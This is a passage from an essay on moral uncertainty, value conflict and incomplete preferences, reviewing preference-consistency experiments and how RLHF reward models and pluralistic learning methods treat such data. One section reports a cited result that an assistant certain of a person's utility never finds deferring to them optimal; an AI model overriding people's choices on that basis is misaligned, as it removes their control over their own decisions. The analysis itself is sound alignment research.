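All these rules assume that Priya has degrees of belief about which theory is true. Non-cognitivists reject this assumption because they regard moral judgments as attitudes more like desires than beliefs. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, points out that uncertainty consists of degrees of belief, so anyone who calls Priya morally uncertain in the strict sense has already assumed that non-cognitivism is false.

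Most people do seem to have something like moral uncertainty, however, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Metaethical Implications*, argue that any plausible account of moral judgment has to accommodate it. Michael Smith used this as an argument against non-cognitivism. A person can be confident that telling the truth is slightly good, or doubtful but inclined to think it extremely good. A belief about goodness has room for both a degree of confidence and a degree of goodness. At any one moment, a desire seems to have only its strength. (Expected choiceworthiness also combines the two into one number, since a credence of 0.9 in a 10-point benefit and a credence of 0.3 in a 30-point benefit both give 9. But it starts with them separate.)

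Some non-cognitivists have responded by adding a belief to the attitude, such as one about what an idealized adviser would want. Makins's simpler answer is that desires can conflict. Psychologists once measured attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive, which put someone with strong feelings on both sides in the same place as someone with none. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative parts separately, and this revealed that people can be strongly drawn to something and strongly averse to it at once. Makins argues that this ambivalence can play the role of moral doubt, because it comes in degrees, varies over time and is distinct from how important the judgment is.

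If he is right, and non-cognitivism is true, Priya is in much the same position as the job seeker. She is drawn to two ways of deciding about the house, and there is no moral fact about which is correct. Her utility set would be the same as before, but the conflict reading would describe it better. Makins says ambivalence requires a fundamentally different response from uncertain belief. Priya would be mistaken to look for evidence about which attitude is true, though she might still reflect on which one she is willing to act on.

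The other two kinds of uncertainty don't require a moral truth, but they do require some fact to discover. Priya assumed that her aunt had a settled view. If the aunt is torn too, every complete utility function that Priya attributes to her is wrong, including the ones that fit all her past choices. Manski and Sheshinski explicitly assume that people have stable underlying utility functions, and set aside more radical theories that deny this. Their assumption is a reasonable simplification in a model of medical treatment, but anyone asking whether a person's preferences are incomplete can't take it for granted.

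### Is a set without credences still uncertainty?

The unanimity rule ignores credences, but someone can be uncertain without having precise ones. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) credits Manski with distinguishing uncertainty, where the data are of a kind that could identify the quantity a planner needs to know, from ambiguity, where the data can only narrow it to a range. A utility set without credences represents ambiguity in this sense, because it lists the possibilities without ranking them.

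Manski doesn't think credences are essential for rational choice either. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), he argues that any decision rule is rational if it respects dominance, which roughly means never choosing an option when another is sure to be at least as good and might be better. Maximizing expected utility respects dominance, but he gives it no special status.

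Even Dev's wish to keep both homes available doesn't show that he has credences about his future tastes. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon consider preferences on which adding options never makes a menu worse. They show that any such preferences with a utility representation can be modeled as those of a person who is unsure what their tastes will be and values each menu as if the worst case will occur. Someone who saw only Dev's choices between menus might therefore be unable to tell whether he was weighing probabilities or just being cautious.

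There are also cases in between, where credences are imprecise. MacAskill and colleagues say that everything in their book could be restated with such credences. Suppose Priya can say only that her credence in T₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8. On the original scales, A beats B by 6 to 4 at one end of the range and 8 to 2 at the other, so she can rank A above B. If her credence could be anything from 0 to 1, she can't rank them and has only the unanimity rule.

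Precise credences don't help Priya rank A against B either, unless she can compare the theories' scales. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, a point on T₂ has 3k/7 times as much weight as a point on T₁. If k could be any positive number, so could this ratio, and allowing every weighting gives the unanimity rule again, as it did for Ruth and Tom. A bare utility set may therefore describe her situation well, even though it leaves out her credences.

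But a bare set can also describe someone who has no hypothesis in mind. Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, define value uncertainty as having a set of values and being unable to decide how to rank them or how far apart they are. They distinguish it from moral uncertainty, which concerns ethical theories, since a person who has never heard of utilitarianism or Kant can be unsure how to rank their values. They also distinguish it from value instability, in which the ranking or the distances change over time. (Dev's changing tastes would be closer to that.)

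One example from Hermerén and colleagues is a Swedish social democratic politician who has several utility functions in mind and wants to promote the interests of the party, the labor unions and their own career. The politician may not know how to order these aims, but this doesn't mean that one function is correct and the others are mistaken. Hermerén and colleagues say that the ordering in such cases can't be settled, which is closer to Sen's assertive incompleteness than to a gap that evidence might fill. Value uncertainty in their sense therefore belongs with the conflict reading, despite its name, unless the politician thinks there is a right answer still to be found.

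## What evidence would tell the readings apart?

Suppose a survey asks people in a large town to choose between A and B, and 60 percent of the anonymous answers are for A. This could happen because 60 percent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. The town would then contain two groups who want different things, which fits the stakeholder reading. It could also happen because each person chooses A six times in ten, in which case the split arises within each person.

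Asking the same person twice would tell the two towns apart. People in the first town never change their answer, while people in the second give a different answer 48 percent of the time. Comparing different people's answers wouldn't help, because two people picked at random disagree 48 percent of the time in both towns (0.6 × 0.4, doubled because either of them could be the one who says A).

### Asking the same person twice

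Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general rule. Count an answer of A as 1 and an answer of B as −1, and let m be the average answer a person would give if we could ask them many times. Someone who always chooses A has an m of 1, and someone who chooses it six times in ten has an m of 0.2. Let τ be the variance of m across the population, which measures how much people's settled tendencies differ. If D_diff is the chance that two different people disagree and D_same is the chance that one person's two answers disagree, then

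D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

This follows from the product of two answers, which is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. The chance of disagreement is therefore (1 − average product)/2. For two different people, the average product is μ², where μ is the average answer in the whole population. For one person asked twice, it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ by the definition of variance. The gap is therefore τ/2, which is 48 percentage points in the first town, where τ is 0.96, and zero in the second, where τ is 0.

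Most populations probably lie in between. If half the people choose A nine times in ten and the other half choose it three times in ten, the split is still 60/40, but people disagree with themselves 30 percent of the time, so the gap is 18 points.

The same split can also arise in a third way. Perhaps 20 people in every 100 prefer A and the other 80 can't rank the options, but the survey makes them choose, so they toss a coin. Half of the 80 say A, which brings the total to 60. Saravanan and colleagues show that when anonymous, forced answers split 60/40, the share of people who can't rank the options could be anything from zero to 80 percent. An investigator who wants to know both τ and this share needs two kinds of question, because repeating the question reveals only τ and letting people decline to choose reveals only the share.

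In a test on simulated data, a program had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, tailor its response to each person, or ask more questions. It did little better than chance with only anonymous answers, but reliably recovered the right decision with repeat answers and an option to decline. But the simulation matches the theory's assumptions, and real people may not. The rule assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first, except through their settled tendencies. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are.

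Even perfect repeats of a question mostly wouldn't show which reading is right, because different causes can produce the same pattern of answers. Three people could each choose A six times in ten for different reasons. One is torn between two values, another doesn't know which of two moral theories is true and goes with whichever seems more convincing that day, and the third isn't reading the question.

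A steady answer doesn't show that someone has no conflict or doubt. The job seeker who falls back on security will pick the part-time job every time without having settled what family is worth. Priya may choose to sell the house every time we ask, even though she has only 70 percent credence in the impartial theory.

### How often people contradict themselves

Much of the data that companies use to train AI systems comes from people who rate chatbot replies, and the usual method of training on these ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether the ratings express preferences at all. In PRISM, a dataset of scores out of 100, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs, about a fifth, the two scores were at least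 15 points apart.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the exchanges were exactly the same. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", where the rater had no opinion to report, and 14 to preferences the rater constructed on the spot. They attribute four to measurement failures, such as careless reading, and only one to a genuine preference that was still unsettled.

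That breakdown depends heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They count the greeting as a non-attitude because it gives people nothing to have a preference about, and the role-model answer as a constructed preference because it could seem either balanced or evasive. This is plausible, but the scores fit the conflict reading and the uncertainty reading equally well. Someone who scores an answer 87 and then 54 could be torn between balance and directness, or could believe that one of them is the right standard but not know which.

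Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, they compared 281 pairs of scores for requests with the same meaning but different wording. In about 17 percent of the pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls a score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0. The wording effects suggest more than random inattention, but a person who skims is also more likely to be misled by wording.

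They also found that the more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests, so inconsistency doesn't simply average out in a large sample.

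Consistency can also mislead in the other direction. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give steady scores, so the formula will count their disagreement as a lasting difference between people. That difference may be about what the word means, though, and the raters might agree entirely about which reply they would rather receive.

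People are also inconsistent about replies written for them personally. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one reply much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some who didn't repeat their choice may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

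These 75 comparisons can't show how much people differ from one another, because nobody else judged the same replies. Measuring that requires many people to answer the same questions more than once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) did this with choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. It repeated six of the choices over as many as ten sessions, swapping the patients' left and right positions and reordering their details so that participants were less likely to notice the repetition. It measured how often participants agreed with one another and how often each gave the same answer to a repeated question.

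*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a similar task over up to five sessions and asked each repeated question twice in every session. If someone's answers match within each session but differ between weeks, they have probably changed their mind, whereas a change of values is much less likely to explain contradictory answers within the hour. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Those who dropped out or failed the attention checks may well have been less consistent, so the results could overstate how stable people are in general.

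### Letting people say they don't know

A more direct approach is to ask people whether they can rank the options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 and $2 respectively. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The experimenters used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and could pay them according to what those estimates implied about gambles they hadn't seen. They left every "don't know" out of the estimates, so people had a reason to use that answer when they meant it.

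About 39 percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. The comparisons were between simple gambles for small sums. When the experimenters hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as long formulas, 76 percent of a new group said at least once that they didn't know.

"Don't know" seems to mean something different from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. People tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs and to say "don't know" about those with very different payoffs. We would expect this if they had trouble weighing a gain in one case against a loss in the other.

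The experiment also suggests that most of the difficulty in ranking the gambles came from tastes, in this case how much risk to accept, rather than uncertainty about the word of the day. If uncertainty were the main cause, people with firm beliefs about the word should have had few gaps, but 36 percent of them said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43 percent of those with uncertain beliefs. When known odds replaced the dictionary, the figure was 37 percent, close to the original 39 percent.

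This counts against doubt about the facts, but not against the uncertainty reading as a whole. A person may have a definite attitude to risk without knowing what it is, much as Dev doesn't know which home he will prefer next winter. Or they may have no definite attitude. In either case, they might naturally say, "I don't know how I rank these."

Nielsen and Rigotti also had each participant make the same comparisons without the "don't know" and "same" options. Participants reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated when those options were available. Reversals were more common on questions where other people more often said "don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal counts as a hidden gap in a person's preferences, 98 percent of participants had incomplete preferences.

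That figure seems much too high. In comparisons where one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, participants failed to rank it higher 11 percent of the time. These failures were almost certainly slips rather than signs of conflict about whether to have more money, so many of the reversals may have been slips too. The correlations don't rule this out, because people probably slip more often on hard questions.

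### Paying to put off a choice

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested choices between real goods, showing participants every possible menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. Some participants had to pick a headset each time. Others could put off the choice, at a cost of £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second if they won a headset. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these participants deferred at nearly half of the menus.

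Among people who had to choose, 57 percent made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking. Among those who could defer, 71 percent made consistent choices, counting only the menus where they chose. But it is easier to be consistent over fewer choices, and the 14-point gap shrinks to about 4 points after correcting for how often random choices would pass the same test.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how hard they generally find decisions. Among the most indecisive third, 47 percent were fully consistent when they had to choose, and 78 percent when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in ordinary experiments comes from forcing people to choose before they have a preference, which is also a problem for algorithms that learn from forced choices.

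The two experiments bear on the uncertainty reading because they differed in what people could learn by deferring. In the first, people could try on the headsets before making their final choice, so they might have deferred to buy information. If that were their only reason, they should have stopped deferring in the second experiment, where they learned nothing new, but they deferred about as often. This is some evidence that people want to put off a hard choice even when waiting won't inform them. However, the fee was also half as large in the second experiment, which may have hidden a fall in demand for deferral. People who get no new information can also still use the time to think.

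Another design, by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, combines deferral with the small-improvement argument. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, people could commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash and receive a small bonus, or give up the bonus and choose a week later. Someone who was indifferent would take the bonus, so giving it up suggests that the lottery and the cash were incomparable. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this inference assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. A person who expects to learn by next week which they want would also give up the bonus to wait, just as Dev would pay to keep both homes available.

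A test of small improvements can rule out indifference, but it can't separate the readings alone. It could give people a "don't know" pair again with one option slightly improved, and count how often they still answer "don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti ran a related check, but it looked only at whether people who stated a strict preference after an improvement preferred the improved option. Pairs that people had called equally good passed about as often as "don't know" pairs.

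### Tossing a coin

Cettolin and Riedl looked for gaps by letting people leave a choice to chance. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen color from one of two urns. They knew how many red and black balls were in the first urn, and these numbers changed by five from one question to the next. They didn't know the mix in the second urn, which never changed. For each of the 21 questions, they could choose an urn or let a fair random device choose for them.

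Anyone who assigns the unknown urn a definite chance of winning should be indifferent at one point at most, and so use the device no more than once. About half the participants used it repeatedly. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone used the device repeatedly, so the participants probably weren't confused or just not bothering to work out small differences.

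However, some people simply like a coin toss. In a follow-up experiment, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues summarize, about half of those who had repeatedly chosen the toss would never pay even a small amount for it, and about a third always would. Someone who can't rank the urns has a reason to accept a free toss but no clear reason to pay for one. Cettolin and Riedl therefore took those who would never pay to have incomplete preferences and those who always would to have a taste for randomizing. Willingness to pay for the toss is, if anything, evidence against incomplete preferences.

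In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) identify three reasons people deliberately randomize: indifference, hedging and inability to rank the options. They designed a mechanism to determine which choices a broad range of complete preferences could produce, and attributed only the other choices to incomplete preferences. They found that flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't account for people's choices. This is stronger evidence of incomplete preferences than a count of how often people randomize.

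These experiments are mostly about unknown chances rather than conflicting values, so they are only indirect evidence about utility sets. They also studied individuals, whereas Ruth and Tom might ask for a coin toss because it was fair, even if each of them had a complete ranking.

### A definite weight or no definite weight

None of these tests separates someone who has a weighting they can't identify from someone who has no definite weighting. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, draws this distinction for probabilities. A person's judgment is imprecise if they are committed to one definite probability but can't say exactly what it is. It is indeterminate if they treat more than one probability as permissible to act on. Someone whose judgment is indeterminate may know their own mind, and asking them more questions would not uncover an exact number.

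The same distinction applies to weights on values, and it leads to different choices. If the job seeker gives weight w to interesting work and the rest to family time, the research post (A) beats the part-time job (B) when w is above 0.5 and the office job (C) when w is above 0.4. B beats C when w is below 0.6.

Now suppose that, with all three jobs on offer, the job seeker would accept either A or B. If they have a definite weight, it must be exactly 0.5. A and B then score 5 each and C scores 4, so the job seeker should turn down C whenever A or B is available. But if every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible, E-admissibility lets them accept C when only one of A and B is also on offer. Levi's own example has the same structure, with two opposite bets and the option of not betting.

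The evidence would be even clearer if the job seeker chose C over A on one occasion and C over B on another. The first choice requires a weight of at most 0.4 and the second a weight of at least 0.6, so no single weight allows both, even an unknown one. This is probably the best choice-based test of whether a definite weight exists, because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of their own state of mind.

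Experimenters could easily misread the result. A job seeker who chose this way in pairs and then took A when offered all three would break the consistency condition that Costa-Gomes and colleagues used to score the headset choices, so they would count the job seeker as irrational.

A person whose weight drifts is also hard to distinguish from a person with no definite weight. If the job seeker cares more about family on some days and more about work on others, they will sometimes choose C over A, sometimes choose C over B, and never choose C from all three. An experimenter could reduce this problem by asking all the questions in one sitting and, after each choice, asking whether another option would also have been acceptable. The test would then rely on these answers as much as on the choices, so it would be less independent of what people say about themselves.

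The test can show whether someone has a definite weight, but not which reading is correct. If Priya averages her two theories at a fixed exchange rate, she acts on a definite weight although she is uncertain. If she accepts any rate from 1 to 5, she can leave both pairs open although she thinks one theory is true. Ruth and Tom would also leave both pairs open until they agreed on a rate. The distinction does rule out one common version of the uncertainty reading, on which a person already has exact trade-offs and only needs help finding them.

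### New facts and new arguments

Even if choices at one time can't separate doubt from conflict, the way people respond to learning might separate them. In principle, Priya should be willing to pay an adviser who knew for certain which moral theory was true. Dev might pay for a trial month in the flat. Ruth and Tom would have no use for an adviser who told them which of their preferences was correct, and the job seeker might reasonably say that no such fact exists. Real advisers are much less reliable, but we could still learn something by asking people what they would want to know before choosing and what they would do with the answer.

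The way people change their minds could also help tell the readings apart. Suppose Priya is about to read a book that will either raise her credence in T₁ from 0.7 to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. If she is coherent, she must think the two results equally likely, so that her expected credence stays at 0.7. If she could tell beforehand that the book would lower it, she should have lowered it already. The job seeker doesn't face this constraint. They may know that visiting their parents will make them care more about family time, yet have no reason to change the weights now. Predictable shifts would therefore be some evidence of value conflict rather than uncertainty, although they could also come from someone who is uncertain and reasons badly.

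There is good evidence that people's stated trade-offs shift predictably. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment about a polluted beach. One program would clean the whole beach for $750,000 a year, and another would clean part of it for $250,000. When people chose directly, 48 percent picked the full cleanup. Others stated the cost that would make the two programs equally good, and only 12 percent of their answers implied the same preference. The experimenters had predicted the direction of this effect because they expected people to give more weight to the more prominent consideration when choosing. Random carelessness wouldn't produce such a shift. The shift fits people who care about both clean beaches and money and have no settled rate for trading one against the other, though it doesn't show that they would refuse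 to call one of the two answers a mistake.

The obvious next step would be to ask them. Cailloux and Destercke note that people, including the statistician Leonard Savage, sometimes change their preferences when they think longer or see the same problem from a different angle. After going back over a choice between lotteries that violated his own axioms, Savage reversed one of his preferences and said he had corrected an error. Someone who says this treats one ranking as right and the other as wrong, as the uncertainty reading requires. But the job seeker could take the research post, come to care less about evenings at home, and say that neither their old weights nor their new ones were mistaken.

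## How is the set learned under each reading?

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, judgements or other behavior, usually so an AI system can act on it. The standard method produces a reward model, which is a single utility function that scores an AI system's outputs, rather than a utility set. In the survey where 60 percent of anonymous answers favored A, this method gives the same result for a town with two fixed camps, a town of people who waver, and a town where most people toss a coin.

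### From a 60/40 split to a single score

The usual starting point, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score r, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

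Training finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable. With 60 answers for A and 40 for B, those scores give A a predicted chance of 0.6. The gap d between the scores then satisfies e^d = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so d is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The comparisons determine only this gap, since adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction. In practice, the scorer is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared.

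A system that maximizes this score picks A every time. Developers usually soften this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting formula, in which the chance of each reply is proportional to its original chance times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β sets the penalty's strength. If the original model gave A and B equally often, a β of 1 produces A 60 percent of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to 98 percent.

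If the answers for B were mistakes, it is sensible to pick A nearly always. Doing so is much harder to defend if 40 percent of the town wants B, or if the people answering had no view about which was better.

### Learning one person's conflicting values

On the conflict reading, the learner has to let people accept more than one option. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), each observation consists of a menu S and the subset K of options that the person would accept. Offered the research post (A) and the part-time job (B), the job seeker would accept both, so K is {A, B}. Offered A and the improved research post (A+), they would accept only A+, so K is {A+}.

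The method assumes that several hidden utilities ν₁, …, ν_d lie behind these answers. It starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that tend to give similar options similar scores. It then updates this distribution using the likelihood of each answer:

p(K | S, ν) = ∏_{pairs x, y in K} [1 − ∏ᵢ I(νᵢ(x) > νᵢ(y)) − ∏ᵢ I(νᵢ(y) > νᵢ(x))] × ∏_{z in S but not K} ∏ᵢ [1 − ∏_{x in K} I(νᵢ(z) > νᵢ(x))]

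Here I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the likelihood is always 0 or 1. The likelihood is 1 when no accepted option beats another accepted option on every function, and no rejected option beats all the accepted ones on any function. A single answer that breaks either condition rules out a candidate set of utilities. Replacing each I with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores can allow for mistaken answers.

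These conditions allow only one answer on a menu of two, ties aside, but can allow more on larger menus. For the three jobs, {A, B} and {A, B, C} both have a likelihood of 1, so the formula can't distinguish someone who accepts only the jobs that are best by u₁ or u₂ from someone who accepts every maximal job. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) uses a stricter version, which requires that, for each rejected option, some accepted option is better on every function. This is the rule of maximality, and it would treat the job seeker's rejection of the office job (C) as a mistake. Anyone using these methods therefore needs to know, or find out, which rule the person follows.

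Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon demonstrate their method on a simulated person with two known utilities over options numbered from 1 to 9. Option 6.8 scores 9.47 and 3.05, and option 2.8 scores lower on both, at 7.25 and 1.79, so the person accepts only 6.8. Option 5.2 scores 9.1 and 8.88, which is lower than 6.8 on the first utility but higher on the second, so the person accepts both 5.2 and 6.8. From 100 choices among 60 options, the method recovered both utilities, up to changes that preserve the order of the scores.

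Those changes can affect which jobs Levi's convex version of E-admissibility permits. Raising the office job's score from 4 to 9 on both functions preserves the order of all the jobs on each, so it changes no choice between them under the unanimity rule. But the office job would then be best by the equal average of the two functions, with 9 to the others' 5, and would beat a coin flip between A and B. Levi's rule would therefore permit the office job at 9 and exclude it at 4, although the data are the same. Asking about lotteries as well as jobs would help because, by the representation theorem, lotteries fix each function's scale up to a multiplier and a constant.

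The learned functions also come without labels. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies a similar method to a real student's 160 choices among 50 pictures of ellipses and predicts held-out choices with 84 percent accuracy. The relevant criteria were how round the ellipses were and how well they lined up with the axes, but the results don't show which function corresponds to which criterion. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga select the number of functions by testing how well different numbers predict held-out choices. This is a sensible way to predict behavior, but it doesn't measure how many values a person has.

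The paper also states that its model covers two causes of incomparability. One laptop buyer may care about both speed and weight, while another may not know whether they will use the laptop for simulations or office work. The same utility set represents both buyers, so a good fit is not evidence for the conflict reading over the uncertainty reading.

A different approach is to name the values first. Few researchers seem to do this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 94 alignment papers it reviewed don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from a list of relevant values and learns both how well each action serves each value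 and how much weight each agent gives that value. The paper tests the method on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network modeled on Shanghai's. The result is easier to interpret, but it gives every agent a definite set of weights, so it doesn't fit the job seeker, who has no such set.

### When people have to pick one

Most preference data comes from people who had to choose a single winner. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that this can make a perfectly rational person look error-prone. They suppose that someone with two utilities settles each forced choice by drawing a weight at random from a narrow range around some average t. If options x and y differ by Δ₁ on the first function and Δ₂ on the second, the chance of choosing x is approximately

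Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how much the weight varies. The table applies this to the job seeker, with an average weight of 0.5 and a τ of 0.1.

| Choice | Gap on u₁ | Gap on u₂ | Gap on their average | Chance of choosing the first job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A or C | 6 | −4 | 1 | 84% |
| A+ or B | 11 | −9 | 1 | 69% |
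| A or B | 10 | −10 | 0 | 50% |

An observer who assumed a single utility function would see someone choosing the "worse" job 16 percent of the time in one comparison and 31 percent in another. But the job seeker never makes a mistake when the two functions agree. The apparent errors increase with the size of the trade-off, even though the gap in average utility is the same in the first three rows. A standard reward model cannot represent this, because it assumes equal gaps in score produce equal error rates.

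The misreading can affect whether an AI assistant lets a person decide. Suppose an assistant is certain that A is worth 5 and C is worth 4, and attributes the job seeker's choices of C to error. Letting them decide has an expected value of 0.84 × 5 + 0.16 × 4 = 4.84, which is less than the 5 the assistant expects from choosing A without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that deferring is never optimal for an assistant that is certain of a person's utility and regards them as error-prone.

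The result depends on the person resolving trade-offs somewhat randomly, which seems plausible for many choices but not all. If the job seeker always defaults to security and chooses B, a reward model would assign B a much higher reward than the alternative.

One problem with letting people accept both options is that they may do so when the two are nearly tied. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model near-ties separately, with a single utility function and a threshold below which the person can't tell options apart. A modest improvement to one option should settle a near-tie, but not a conflict like the one between A and B.

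### Learning what different people want

As with the survey of the two towns, the learner needs a name or code number to show which answers came from the same person. Residents who never waver but weigh the two values differently from one another could produce the same percentages as the job seeker.

On the stakeholder reading, a further problem is that no method can recover a population's average utility from anonymous comparisons, as Shirali and colleagues show. Suppose everyone chooses A six times in ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each person's utility gap, and therefore the average gap, is 0.41 in favor of A. Now suppose three quarters of people choose A four times in five, and the other quarter choose it once in a thousand. The overall split is still 60/40, but the majority's gap is 1.39 in favor of A and the minority's is 6.91 in favor of B, so the average gap is 0.69 in favor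 of B.

This calculation treats consistency as strength of feeling. Someone who almost always chooses B counts as caring about it intensely, even though they might care only mildly and answer carefully. So knowing who gave each answer lets the learner estimate Ruth's and Tom's utility functions separately, but someone still has to make the difficult comparison between them.

Building on work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, Shirali and colleagues show that pooled training ranks replies by a form of Borda count rather than by average utility. A reply's Borda count is how often it beats an alternative drawn at random. In one of their examples, three equally common types of people judge short, medium and long summaries. The first type scores them 0, 1 and 4, the second 4, 1 and 0, and the third 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries have the highest average, 4/3, but training favors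 medium ones, which every type scores at only 1, because they narrowly win the Borda count, with 50.3 percent of comparisons against each of the others.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives people saw. In another example, raising one reply's share of the alternatives from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data doesn't prevent this. The researchers found similar effects in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying electric vehicles, where a moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed the top-ranked answer.

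Even a little information about annotators helps a lot. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same person, the learner can make an initial correction for the differences between people. If every type of annotator gives feedback on every pair, the learner can find the best policy directly, but only by discarding all the comparisons on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type keeps those comparisons but takes more computing and storage.

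### Whose answers are in the data

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooled training has the same effect on people's welfare as a lottery that draws one annotator at random for each question and does what they would choose. The result assumes that people's utilities are linear in the features the model uses, and that the training questions resemble those the system will face. The makeup of the annotator pool then determines whose preferences have the most influence, whether or not anyone intended it.

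Suppose 60 percent of annotators want a workshop and 40 percent want an orchard, but in the village the figures are 30 and 70 percent. Weighting each workshop answer by 0.5 and each orchard answer by 1.75 corrects the imbalance, and changes the learned gap from 0.41 in favor of the workshop to 0.85 in favor of the orchard. This correction requires a sampling frame, which is a list of the people whose preferences are meant to count, and a record of how the annotators were chosen from it. It also requires adjusting for the number of questions each annotator answers, since otherwise someone who answers 1,000 has ten times the influence of someone who answers 100.

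Even a perfect sample would show only how many people hold each preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues use separate weights for how often people appear in the data and how much their welfare counts. If Tom paid for most of the land, his welfare might count for more, but no number of comparisons between workshops and orchards would reveal that. The researchers also estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Both pooled training and maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities left some annotators worse off than if the model had picked between replies at random.

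A learner can keep people's functions separate in several ways. A mixture model assumes a few types of people, each with its own utility function. If type k makes up a share πₖ of the population, the predicted chance of A is the sum over all types of πₖ times the chance that type k chooses A. The learner estimates the shares, the functions and each person's probable type together. Clustering assigns each person to one group, and a personalized model gives everyone their own function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) combines these ideas by training on a population of types and then inferring a new person's function from a few comparisons.

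Statisticians have modeled differences between raters since the 1970s. Personalized models need many answers from each person, so *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling, which starts from the average rater and moves toward an individual as that person's answers accumulate. Partial pooling works well when raters hold similar views but use the scale differently. It is riskier when their views differ, because the model's estimate for someone with unusual preferences and few recorded answers will look much like the majority's.

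Giving each annotator a reliability score doesn't solve the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no relationship between annotators' inconsistency and their demographic, psychological and behavioral traits. In PluriHarms, their dataset of harm ratings, inconsistency varied more with the theme of the request than with the annotator, so the same person could be consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another.

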